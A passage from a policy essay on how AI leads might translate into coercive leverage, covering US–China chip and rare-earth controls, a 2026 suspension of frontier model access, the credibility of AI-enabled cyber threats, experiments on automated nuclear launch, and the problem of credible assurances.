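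These averages probably overstate how well a threat against a rival would work. Nearly half the TIES cases are pure trade disputes, where the target can often yield without weakening itself militarily. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in the 1990s that states are most willing to sanction their adversaries, even though adversaries concede least. An adversary expects the sender to use any concession against it in the next dispute (f in the inequality). An ally worries less about this, so it concedes more.

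### Slowing a rival or bargaining with it

A state can withhold chips simply to slow a rival's progress. Analysts call this denial, but unlike the threats of denial described earlier, it involves no threat. It is closer to brute force than to coercion because it doesn't depend on the rival's choices. Withholding becomes coercion when the leader demands something and promises to lift the measure if the target complies.

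Using chip controls to deny China computing power conflicts with using them to bargain. If the United States believes that the controls preserve its AI lead, it cannot trade them away without giving up part of that lead. China knows this, so it has reason to doubt any offer to lift them and little incentive to make concessions in return. The controls that matter most for denial are therefore the least useful for bargaining. A government that wants something to trade does better to impose a new restriction that it would be willing to drop.

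### Chips against rare earths, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China have used both kinds of measure against each other. In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, President Trump sharply raised tariffs on Chinese goods, and his administration began requiring a licence for sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with earlier controls. The same month, China restricted exports of several rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars and missiles.

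A truce in May lowered the tariffs, but American officials complained that rare earths were still not arriving. Washington then stopped sales of chip-design software to China. In June, the two governments agreed in London that China would approve rare-earth exports and the United States would remove the restrictions it had added in response. American companies could sell the software again by early July. That month, the administration also agreed to let Nvidia resume H20 sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described this decision as part of the deal over magnets. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

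The second round was larger. In late September 2025, the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) recounts that China greatly widened its rare-earth controls in October. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. He and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of the month, and each side suspended its newest measures for a year. In November, China also suspended its December 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

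The Straits Times concludes that China's export controls helped make Washington back down. China, which trailed the United States in AI, thus obtained concessions from it by threatening to withhold minerals. The concessions were limited, since the United States mostly withdrew restrictions it had just imposed and kept its controls on the most advanced chips. This fits Dan Reiter's view that compellence works better when the demand is to restore the status quo.

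The two governments formally extended the truce on 9 November 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) adds that China's side of the extension also covered industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology while talks on a broader deal continued.

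Less than a week later, the United States announced a new restriction. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese-owned companies, wherever those data centres are. They also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is American-owned.

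The rule could hurt China considerably. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited by The Straits Times, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from renting data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips. Perfect enforcement would put about 40% of the total at risk. The actual loss would be smaller, because enforcement will not be perfect and Chinese companies would replace some of the lost computing power with domestic chips.

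China's Commerce Ministry said that the rule violated the understanding between the two presidents and threatened unspecified countermeasures. The rule took effect anyway on 19 November. Five days later, China extended the pause on its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports instead of letting the pause lapse on 27 November. *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that the pause now ends on 27 January 2027 and that a separate ban on sales to American military users remains in force.

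China's restraint is hard to interpret. The United States did not reinstate any measures or withdraw any in exchange, and The Straits Times found no evidence linking the extension to the return of Jensen Huang, who favours chip sales to China, as head of Nvidia. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told the newspaper that Beijing was keeping a "re-escalation switch" in case of further curbs. Short extensions help with that, because China can retaliate by letting a pause expire, without a new announcement.

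| Measure | What would end it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| American controls on the most advanced chips | No stated concession | Denial |
| American halt to chip-design software, 2025 | Resumed rare-earth exports | Coercion |
| Chinese rare-earth controls of October 2025 | In practice, suspension of new American measures | Mostly coercion |
| Chinese ban on sales to American military users | No stated concession | Denial |
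| American rule on remote computing, November 2026 | No stated concession | Denial |

The purposes in the table are judgements, because governments seldom admit to bargaining with security measures. The purpose of the last rule is the clearest. In BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to stop customers from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, and makes no demand of Beijing. So far, the United States has used its strongest AI lever mainly to slow China. Its one clear attempt at coercion, which involved software, won back supplies that China had recently cut off.

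### Access to frontier models

In June 2026, the US government exercised a more sudden form of control, over access to AI models. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, the government ordered it to suspend access for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards, and it thought the flaw too minor to justify a recall.

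The order applied to close allies as well as rivals. Britain spent the weekend asking for an exemption, and a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). A government trying to extract something from Britain would have said what it wanted in return for an exemption.

At the G7 summit that week, leaders talked, mainly with Lutnick, about letting "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use the models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI, but Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reports no binding outcome.

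The administration first let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 27 June 2026), then lifted the controls altogether on 30 June. *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review* (Ticong, 2026) attributes the decision to a security review, and there is no report of a foreign concession.

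There is no public evidence that the United States or any other state has threatened to cut off a government's access to a frontier model unless that government made a concession, or has granted access in return for one. Private bargaining may have occurred, and the terms for "trusted partners" are not public. But the known facts of the June episode fit denial much better than coercion, because no foreign government could have ended the ban by complying with a demand.

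The closest documented case is a bargain over chips. In 2024, the Emirati AI company G42, whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems in return for a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft and a route to advanced American chips. American officials helped negotiate the deal. The demand was specific, and the Emirates had little domestic supply of chips. But the deal was also partly an offer, so it is better evidence that offering access can win concessions than that threatening to withhold it can.

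Washington has since gained more of the means to bargain over models. In July, a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), described officials deciding which companies and agencies could use new models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. The White House disputed that it approves releases. In September, it asked that the US review new models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The administration also has an unpublished framework for AI models, and it is unclear whether this prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

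### Allies and their own supply

Allies would be easier to coerce this way than China. They depend more on American models, control less that Washington urgently needs and, on Drezner's argument, have less to fear from conceding. American governments have also threatened friendly states with economic measures. The TIES sanctions dataset includes 71 cases in which the United States pressed members of the International Criminal Court to exempt Americans from prosecution. A threat to withdraw models would be most likely to work for demands of that size, such as buying American cloud services or excluding a Chinese supplier.

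Allies have some means of resisting. ASML gives the Netherlands leverage over chip production, and American companies want European customers. B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, stressed at the G7 summit that Europe and the United States rely on each other's technology and that their financial systems are connected. An American threat to European banks' cyber defences would also endanger American banks.

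The June order gave allies a reason to look for substitutes even though it demanded nothing of them. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) called it a "wake-up call". Within a week, The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) reported that the French and German intelligence agencies were working with European companies. Agencies seldom arrange such partnerships in a few days, so their worries about dependence probably began before the order.

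Europe is a long way from replacing the best American models. Ferguson thinks it has only one real AI company, France's Mistral, whose most advanced model ranked 114th on one leaderboard in mid-2026. But European governments could weaken a threat to cut off access without matching the best models. A domestic model good enough to keep hospitals and public offices running would prevent much of the immediate harm, and the main remaining loss would be cutting-edge research and cyber defence.

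Washington can slow this substitution by supplying generously. In August 2026, the State Department launched a programme to speed trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). Such offers make allies more dependent, which would strengthen a later threat. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), which reproduces an Axios report, notes that the Commerce Department can still withdraw access to the models when it sees fit.

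T. Clifton Morgan, who helped to create TIES, told The New York Times that enforcing sanctions can make later threats more believable. But other customers also learn from a cutoff how exposed they are, and allies can build data centres and sign contracts with other suppliers over the following years. If a leading state cut off access often, its threats would probably become more believable while each cutoff did less harm than the last.

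## Making an AI-backed threat believable

A state that supplies chips can prove that it is able to cut off a customer by holding back one shipment. It is much harder to prove that an AI system could black out a rival's cities, and the rival may still doubt that anyone would give the order. The target's estimate of the chance that harm will follow a refusal, p in the inequality, therefore combines two beliefs:

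p = a × w

Here a is the target's estimate of the chance that the challenger can do the harm, and w is its estimate of the chance that the challenger would do it if it could.

In the island example, the challenger with a modest lead threatened a harm of 100, and the target put p at 0.6. The target might have given the cyberattack a 75% chance of working and the challenger an 80% chance of launching it. If it had given the attack only a 40% chance of working, p would have been 0.32, the left side of the inequality would have fallen from 50 to 22, and the target would have kept the island. Even if the target had then been certain that the challenger would launch the attack, the left side would have risen only to 30, which is no more than the target expected to lose by giving in.

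An AI lead could make a state far more able to do harm without making its threats much more believable, because how believable a threat is depends on what the target can see.

### Proving an ability that depends on secrecy

Satellite images can show how many bombers a state has, but not whether the AI model in its data centre can break into a power grid. Published test scores help, but the developer chooses which ones to publish, and a rival cannot repeat the tests without access to the model. Giving the rival access would let it check the scores, but would also give away part of the lead. Even the owner may not know how well a model that sometimes breaks through a simulated network, as Claude Mythos Preview did, would do against a real one.

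Proving that a cyberattack would work can also destroy the ability to carry it out. A new tank still works after the enemy learns about it, but an attack through a software flaw may stop working once the defender knows where the flaw is. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call abilities of this kind clandestine capabilities. In the 1960s, for example, the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret so that the Soviet Union would not make the submarines quieter. A spy ring revealed the secret, the Soviet Union took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover some of the ability.

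A state with a secret capability can stay silent, but then the target has no reason to fear it. The state can announce the capability without revealing the method, but the target may think it is bluffing. Or it can demonstrate the capability, but that may teach the target how to defend itself. In 2016 Robert Work, then the American deputy secretary of defence, described his department's policy as "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." The department must still decide which capabilities to reveal and which to conceal.

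Green and Long suggest that a state deciding whether to reveal a secret ability should ask how unique it is and how easily the adversary could counter it. According to East German intelligence, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. Washington kept it secret because the Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. In 1983, by contrast, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications, to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The method was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist overhauling their procedures. Green and Long's later article, *Conceal or Reveal* (2019), concludes that in long peacetime rivalries states are more likely to reveal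 a secret capability if they might be able to duplicate it and if they doubt that the adversary can respond.

By this reasoning, a leader in AI should hide most of the software flaws it has found but could publish a few to prove that it is good at finding them. Targets could quickly repair the published flaws, but the leader would keep its ability to find others. Proving this ability would support only a general threat, however. A government that believes a rival could probably break into some system may still doubt that the rival could shut down a particular power grid by a given date.

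Proving the specific threat uses up more of the ability behind it. Suppose the challenger has four separate ways into the grid, each with an independent 50% chance of working, so the chance that at least one works is 94%. If it uses one to black out a single town, the chance that at least one of the other three works is 88%. If the defenders then search their systems and close two more, the chance falls to 50%. The demonstration makes the threat more believable but also weakens it, and a target that knows what it has repaired may not stay convinced for long.

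Deception can ease this trade-off for a while. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft were real, while allegedly feeding it false information about how they worked. A 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence of a Soviet system to counter them. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* uses stealth aircraft and early missile defence tests as case studies of how a government can reveal new weapons for strategic advantage. A cyberattacker could likewise close a port for an hour and leave false clues about how it got in, but the defenders can also use AI to examine the evidence and might find the real route.

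Secrecy also makes it harder for the challenger to use its own strength. Very few American officials have a full picture of the country's secret programmes. Green and Long report that in war games even cleared participants may have to take secret weapons on trust, and one American wargamer called them "magic pixie dust". A diplomat who doesn't know what the state can do will struggle to make convincing threats. According to a report republished by The Republic of Agora (2024), revealing a disruptive weapon in a crisis will fail or have unintended consequences unless the United States reforms its security planning.

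The challenger may also prefer to look weak. A strong state gets a better deal if its opponent knows its strength, but if bargaining fails and they go to war, it would rather take the opponent by surprise. Slantchev formally models both motives in *Feigning Weakness* and finds that a strong state may hide its strength during the crisis. A target therefore can't treat either a rival's silence or its boasts about AI as proof of what the rival has.

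Proving a lead also affects rivals' own programmes. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that trade safety for speed while developing a dangerous weapon. In the model, revealing rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on how far apart those capabilities turn out to be.

### What research on cyber coercion found

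Most scholars who study coercion by cyberattack are pessimistic about it. According to a summary in the online magazine War on the Rocks, they argue that cyberattacks rarely do enough damage, that attackers cannot reliably produce a chosen effect on a chosen target at the right time, and that brandishing a cyber weapon can make it useless. The article adds that many studies have found that coercion routinely fails whatever the tool, so cyberattacks may not be much worse than the alternatives. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Coercion and Cyberspace* takes a middle position, in which cyberspace favours the attacker but also creates obstacles to coercion.

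Better AI would probably help an attacker do more damage, since a model that writes exploits quickly would let it attack many systems at once. It might also help with timing, if the attacker could rehearse on an accurate copy of the target's network. It would help much less with demonstrating the threat, because the defender would still learn something from every demonstration and could use its own AI to repair the damage. The leader would have to keep finding new flaws faster than the target closed old ones until the target gave in.

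This is less of a problem for defence. Lonergan (2021), in *Deterrence by Denial in Cyberspace*, argues that threats of punishment, borrowed from nuclear deterrence, fit cyberspace badly and that denial is the better approach. A state that has used AI to fix thousands of flaws in its own hospitals and power stations can announce this without revealing much. An AI lead in cybersecurity is therefore easier to use for deterrence by denial than for extracting concessions through threats.

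States may also gain more from cyber operations when they make no threat. Harknett and Smeets argue in *Cyber campaigns and strategic outcomes* that states run linked cyber operations to achieve strategic results without armed attack, and that strategists go wrong when they think only in terms of coercion. A state that steals a rival's chip designs gets what it wants without having to make a threat believable. A leading state with a short-lived advantage in hacking may do better to use a software flaw for theft and espionage than for blackmail, because theft and espionage work best when the target never finds out.

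### Shows of force

A challenger can try to raise both a and w by moving its forces. In Sechser's dataset of compellent threats, challengers that mobilised troops or held conspicuous manoeuvres after making their demand got full compliance in 81 of 162 episodes (50.0%). Those that did neither got it in 6 of 48 (12.5%). A gap this wide would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

This is one of the largest differences in the data, but the manoeuvres may not have caused the concessions. The states that mobilise may be the ones that care most, and targets may know this from other evidence. Suppose 100 challengers are serious and succeed half the time, while 40 are bluffing and succeed one time in twenty. Ninety of the serious challengers mobilise and none of the bluffers do. Of the 90 that mobilise, 45 succeed (50%). Of the 50 that don't, five serious challengers and two bluffers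 succeed (14%). These figures are close to the real ones, even though mobilising had no effect on any target in this example.

One bias probably works in the other direction. A target that yields at once leaves the challenger no reason to mobilise, so quick successes should end up among the threats made without a show of force, yet that group contains only six successes. This makes it slightly more likely that shows of force help threats succeed, though the comparison controls for nothing else.

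Costly signals, if they do work, may work because the target now expects to lose a war, not because it has learned anything about the challenger's determination. Scholars distinguish two kinds of costly signal. A state sinks costs when it pays for something whatever happens next, and it ties its hands when it makes backing down more painful or fighting more attractive. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilisation does both, because the state has to pay for the troops and the troops make it more likely to win a war. In Slantchev's model, bluffing remains possible even when states can mobilise.

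A state with a lead in AI models has no equivalent of mobilising its forces to show that a threat is serious. It can move a model to a military data centre without anyone noticing, and the move costs so little that a bluffing state would make it too. A state with a lead in fielded systems can send drones, ships and launchers to a disputed island. Its rival can see them arrive, and keeping them there costs money. This is another reason to expect more leverage from AI in weapons than from AI in a laboratory.

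Leaders can also commit themselves by making threats in public. A president who then backs down may lose support at home, which political scientists call an audience cost. In theory this should help democracies, where voters can punish a leader more easily. In Sechser's data, democracies got full compliance 40.0% of the time and other states 42.1%, which is no real difference. This leads him to doubt that public commitments work better than moving troops. The test is crude because it does not separate public threats from private ones.

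### Whether cheap force makes threats weaker

An AI lead would probably let a state use force while spending less money and losing fewer soldiers. Scholars disagree about whether that would make its threats more or less believable.

In her 2016 book *Cheap Threats*, Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues that threats of force are weaker when using force places little burden on the country making them. From late in the Cold War, the United States spared its public the burdens of war by ending conscription, hiring contractors, using drones and precise airpower, sharing the work with allies and borrowing the money. Only a determined government makes a threat that would be a heavy burden to make and carry out, so such a threat is evidence of its determination. If the burden is light, an indifferent government will threaten just as readily, and the target can't tell which kind of government it faces.

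Chamberlain supports this with the record of American threats. In the cases she draws from the International Crisis Behavior dataset, American compellent threats succeeded 55% of the time during the Cold War and 25% afterwards. Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, a review of the book, notes that these rates come from 11 threats and 8 threats, and that chance would produce such a gap about one time in five. He also disputes three of the Cold War successes:

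- In 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles supposedly threatened China with nuclear attack to end the Korean War. There is no evidence that the threat reached Chinese officials, and China conceded nothing that it had not already agreed to.
- In 1970 the United States sent ships to the Mediterranean when Syria invaded Jordan. Sechser thinks the aim was to keep the Soviet Union out, and that mechanical breakdowns and Jordanian resistance stopped the Syrian tanks.
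- In December 1972 American aircraft bombed Hanoi and Haiphong, and North Vietnam soon signed a peace agreement. It was almost identical to one that Hanoi had accepted three months earlier, and the United States had to carry out its threat to get it.

Without these three cases, the Cold War success rate falls from 55% to 27%, almost the same as the 25% afterwards. Sechser argues that the three cases are too ambiguous to prove that American threats ever had a golden age, not that they were clear failures. With so few cases, reclassifying two or three can change the conclusion, both in Sechser's recount and in Chamberlain's original figures.

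Sechser also asks why anyone would doubt that the United States would use force if force really were cheap for it. Chamberlain answers that targets doubt American staying power. In her case studies, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi expected the United States to "drop a few bombs and go home". Sechser replies that this would make force too expensive, not too cheap. Bombing was easy, but subduing a stubborn government would have taken a long ground war, which the United States did not want to fight. President Obama said openly in 2011 that he would not send ground troops to Libya, and Gaddafi understood the American position.

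Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in *Deterrence in the Drone Age* (2014) that cheap force can make a threat more believable, not less. Strategists have long admired expensive commitments such as the American troops in Cold War Germany, whose deaths in a Soviet invasion would have drawn the United States into the war. Zegart objects that such commitments may show that a state is willing to start fighting but not that it is willing to continue. One American soldier in Afghanistan cost about $2.1 million a year, while a Reaper drone cost about $12 million to buy, a tenth of the price of an F-22 fighter, and put no pilot at risk. She argues that voters will support a drone campaign for longer, so a threat to keep one going is easier to believe.

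Zegart later surveyed 259 foreign officers studying at American military colleges between 2015 and 2017. According to Stanford's account of the study, she found that expensive threats may be less credible than scholars had assumed. She limits the claim to states with armed drones facing states without them, and has in mind future drones that could survive in defended airspace. She also expects opponents to develop countermeasures. The officers were experienced, but they were answering questions in a classroom rather than deciding whether to give in to a real threat.

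Others doubt that drones coerce well even under good conditions. In an article quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021), Grieco and J. Wesley Hutto conclude that drones are very good at harming terrorists but poor at conveying clear threats and promises of restraint. Their article is about armed groups, and governments may respond differently.

Chamberlain and Zegart can both be right, because they are describing different costs. Suppose a target faces one of ten possible governments, which value an island at 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and does not know which. A night of bombing costs 5, so all ten would order it. A year-long campaign costs 55, so only the five that value the island at 60 or more would see it through. A target that can endure a night but not a year would put w at 0.5, and the first night's bombing would not change that estimate, because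 all ten governments would have ordered it. This is the problem Chamberlain describes. In Zegart's case, drones cut the cost of the whole year, say to 5. All ten governments would then see it through, and w would be 1, even though the threat had cost nothing to make.

The question is therefore whether AI makes the entire campaign cheap, up to the point where the target would give in, or only the opening strikes. Against a small state with weak air defences, cheap autonomous drones might make the entire campaign cheap. Occupying cities and governing a hostile population would probably remain expensive for much longer. And if the target can retaliate, the price of the drones is a small part of what the challenger stands to lose. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used drones in huge numbers, so Zegart's condition that only one side has them is harder to meet than it was in 2014. An AI lead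 could restore that one-sided advantage for a time if the leader's drones were the only ones that could find their targets with their radio links jammed.

### Handing the decision to a machine

A challenger whose will is in doubt could try to make its threat believable by giving up control over whether to carry it out. Strategists compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel is likely to win. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz think that automated nuclear launch could work this way. A leader might hesitate to use nuclear weapons because the enemy would retaliate, but a computer would launch if its conditions were met, unless it had been programmed to take the consequences into account.

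The Soviet Union came close to building such a system. Once officials had switched it on, Dead Hand, also called Perimeter, used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected them and then found no working communications link to the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker. The system was only semi-automatic, and it was meant to guarantee retaliation.

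In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether automation would also help an aggressor. They asked British citizens and Members of Parliament (MPs) to imagine that in 2030 Russia had invaded Estonia, a member of NATO, whose members promise to defend one another under Article 5. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin himself decides whether to launch. In the other, he announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order and, in the automated version, that the system is on.

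In September 2023, Schwartz and Horowitz randomly assigned 800 citizens to read one of the two versions. Those who read about the automated system thought it 12.3 percentage points more likely that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed crossing it, compared with 10.9% of those who read that Putin would decide. Even so, between 42% and 47% of each group supported crossing it.

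The wording of this first experiment may have exaggerated the contrast by stating outright that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. A second experiment in February 2024, with about 1,060 citizens, omitted that sentence and its counterpart. Citizens still found the automated threat more believable. They were also somewhat less willing to cross the line, but that difference was not statistically significant.

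In October 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz tested the softer wording on 117 MPs, who each read an automated and a non-automated version of the threat in random order. The MPs were about nine points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. But they put the chance that Russia would carry out the threat at about 39% in both versions.

| Experiment | Belief that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | Support for crossing the line | Belief that Russia might launch by accident |
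|---|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 citizens, 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, 2024 | No significant difference | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

The MPs' answers are puzzling because Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automation to make people back down by making the threat more believable. The researchers suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a machine was in charge, since nobody can reason with it, and may have wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Or MPs may have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters if they could point to an unprecedented danger. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and with 117 people, it could also have missed a modest difference in belief.

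Schwartz and Horowitz also expected automation to make citizens feel more threatened by Russia, more willing to spend on defence and less willing to give up British nuclear weapons. In the first experiment, automation had no significant effect on any of these. They think the answers were already near the end of the scale because any explicit nuclear threat alarms people. The experiment compared two nuclear threats, so it does not show that making one has no such effects.

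In the first experiment, automation raised p, the perceived chance of a nuclear attack after defiance, by 12.3 points. It also raised the perceived chance of a mistaken launch even if NATO stayed behind the line, which is part of q, by more than 13 points. The difference between the two did not grow, so under the inequality citizens should have been no more willing to comply, yet they became more reluctant to defy Putin. Perhaps they did not weigh the two risks against each other, or perhaps they thought an accident more likely once NATO aircraft were in the air. Schwartz and Horowitz think that fear of accidents may itself encourage a target to back down.

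The experiments do not show that automation would help a state extract concessions. In the scenario, Russia has already seized Estonia and wants NATO to stay out. NATO can comply by doing nothing, and Sechser's coding rules treat threats that protect a seizure as deterrence. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that the deterrence label is partly subjective, since Russia is also asking NATO to abandon part of a commitment. They expect automated threats to keep their advantage in compellence, though with lower success rates overall, and suggest that later experiments could test this expectation.

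Automated threats seem harder to use for compellence. Sensors can detect a missile launch, so a machine can enforce an order not to launch one. It would be much harder to build a machine that could judge whether a government had closed a research programme or handed over all its documents, and then call off the attack in time. An automated threat is better suited to a state that seizes territory and wants to deter others from retaking it.

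The experiments also left out how hard it is for a state to prove that it has such a system, because participants were told that intelligence agencies had confirmed it. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) returns to this problem. No state would share the source code of its launch system, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Leaders dislike giving up control, so a target may doubt that anyone has switched such a system on. And if automation impresses opponents, states have a reason to pretend they have it. Suppose a target thinks there is a 30% chance that the system is real, and that a real one would raise its estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack by 12.3 points. The announcement then raises the estimate by less than four points.

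Schwartz and Horowitz think even this partial belief might make a target consider backing down. They expect the claim to be more convincing from a government that is losing a war, or from an autocrat who does not trust the army. They call the effects they measured "meaningful but modest".

Automating a threat does not require an AI lead. The Soviet Union built Dead Hand with Cold War technology, and simple rules would be enough for the system in the Estonian scenario. States have the most reason to automate if they fear a strike on their leadership or expect to lose a conventional war, which is more likely to be true of the AI leader's targets than of the AI leader itself. A nuclear-armed rival that fell behind in AI might automate its retaliation to convince the leader that a disarming strike would fail.

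Automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons carries severe dangers. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not report it as an attack. An automated system might have launched a retaliatory strike. Even rare errors add up, since a system with a 1% chance of launching by mistake each month would have about an 11% chance of doing so within a year. Machine learning makes the problem worse, because engineers cannot easily see how such a system reaches its decisions and have almost no data on nuclear war to train it on.

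Keeping a person in the process helps only if that person is willing and has time to overrule the machine. People tend to trust computers too much, and an officer in Petrov's position today might accept the alarm. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped out about a trillion dollars of stock market value within minutes. Prices recovered, but nobody can undo a nuclear strike. Hackers could also trigger a launch to start a war between their enemies, or disable the system before an attack.

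The United States, China, Britain and France have made some public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but Russia has not. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend a binding agreement among nuclear powers against automated launch, though they concede that it might be impossible to verify. They also advise nuclear-armed states to make their forces better able to survive an attack, since a government confident it could retaliate has less reason to automate the decision to launch.

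## Why a stronger state's promises of restraint are harder to believe

Automating a threat may convince a target that it will be harmed if it refuses, but cannot convince it that it will be safe if it complies. Schelling pointed out that "one more step and I shoot" works only if the listener also believes "and if you stop, I won't", since someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop.

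A state making a compellent threat must promise to spare a target that complies, and also to make no further demands. In Schelling's example, a gunman who orders someone to move back a mile must promise not to shoot if they obey, and not to come back for a second mile. In the inequality, doubts about the first promise raise q, the chance of harm despite compliance, and doubts about the second raise f, the expected loss to later demands. Schelling thought such promises were hard to prove in advance, except through a long record of keeping one's word.

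Scholars paid little attention to this problem during the Cold War because neither superpower could safely attack the other, so each could easily believe that the other would hold back if left alone. Since then, American governments have mostly tried to change the behaviour of weaker states, which have no such protection, but they still talk mainly about threats. Pauly counted the statements in American National Security Strategy documents since 1987 and found on average thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

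### Fighting a losing war to prevent the next demand

In the usual model of a crisis, a weak target should give in to a strong state's believable threat. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser also accounts for how the target's choice affects later demands. A target may then fight a war it expects to lose, even if it fully believes the threat, knows how strong the challenger is and trusts it to keep the present settlement. That settlement covers only the present demand, and the challenger cannot bind itself to make no more demands.

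Suppose a strong state demands a border district worth 10 to its neighbour. In a war, the neighbour would lose the district and another 30. It would lose 10 by yielding and 40 by refusing, so it should yield. But suppose it thinks that yielding would invite five more demands of the same size, while a hard fight, even a lost one, would discourage them. It would then expect to lose 60 by yielding, so it should fight.

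The strong state could still avoid the war by compensating its neighbour with something worth more than 20, or by asking for less. Sechser thinks strong states are less likely to do enough of either because they tend to underestimate how much the target would lose by yielding. In the example, a challenger that thinks its neighbour fears only two further demands puts that loss at 30. It expects the neighbour to yield, so it offers nothing, and war follows. The mistake is easy to make because a government that wants only one district knows its own intentions and may not see why anyone would doubt them.

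Sechser illustrates the model with the Soviet demands on Finland in 1939. Moscow offered a side payment of about twice as much land as it was asking for. But it also wanted Finland to demolish its fortifications near the border, and the forest it offered did not make up for losing defenses that Finland would have needed against any later demand.

Sechser later found, in a statistical study, that targets resist more when a further demand looks more likely. This is a better test of the theory than a single case, which can only illustrate it.

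### An experiment on power and trust

Cebul and colleagues offer a simpler explanation of the same behaviour. Even a target that does not care about its reputation may refuse because it expects the strong state to keep pressing whatever it does, so it would gain nothing by giving in. In the inequality, Sechser's explanation depends on f and theirs mainly on q. The two explanations call for different remedies, because a side payment can offset f but does little to persuade a target that expects to suffer even if it complies.

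In their theory, a state that is likely to win a war is more willing to fight one, which makes its threats more believable. For the same reason, it is more willing to threaten again after the target has complied, which makes its promises less believable. The theory does not predict which effect will be larger, but it does predict that a reputation for restraint, which a state earns by leaving compliant targets alone, will make its promises more believable without weakening its threats.

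To test this, they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Respondents played a foreign policy adviser in 2025. In the scenario, a fictional Chinese president demands that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. He threatens "more active measures" if it refuses and says he looks forward to peaceful relations afterwards. American experts explain that China would then harass and possibly fight American patrols to drive them out of nearby waters.

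The researchers randomly varied whether the United States or China had military superiority in the region and would win a conflict there. They also randomly varied whether China had kept to a 2020 deal dividing another island chain with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam to renegotiate it.

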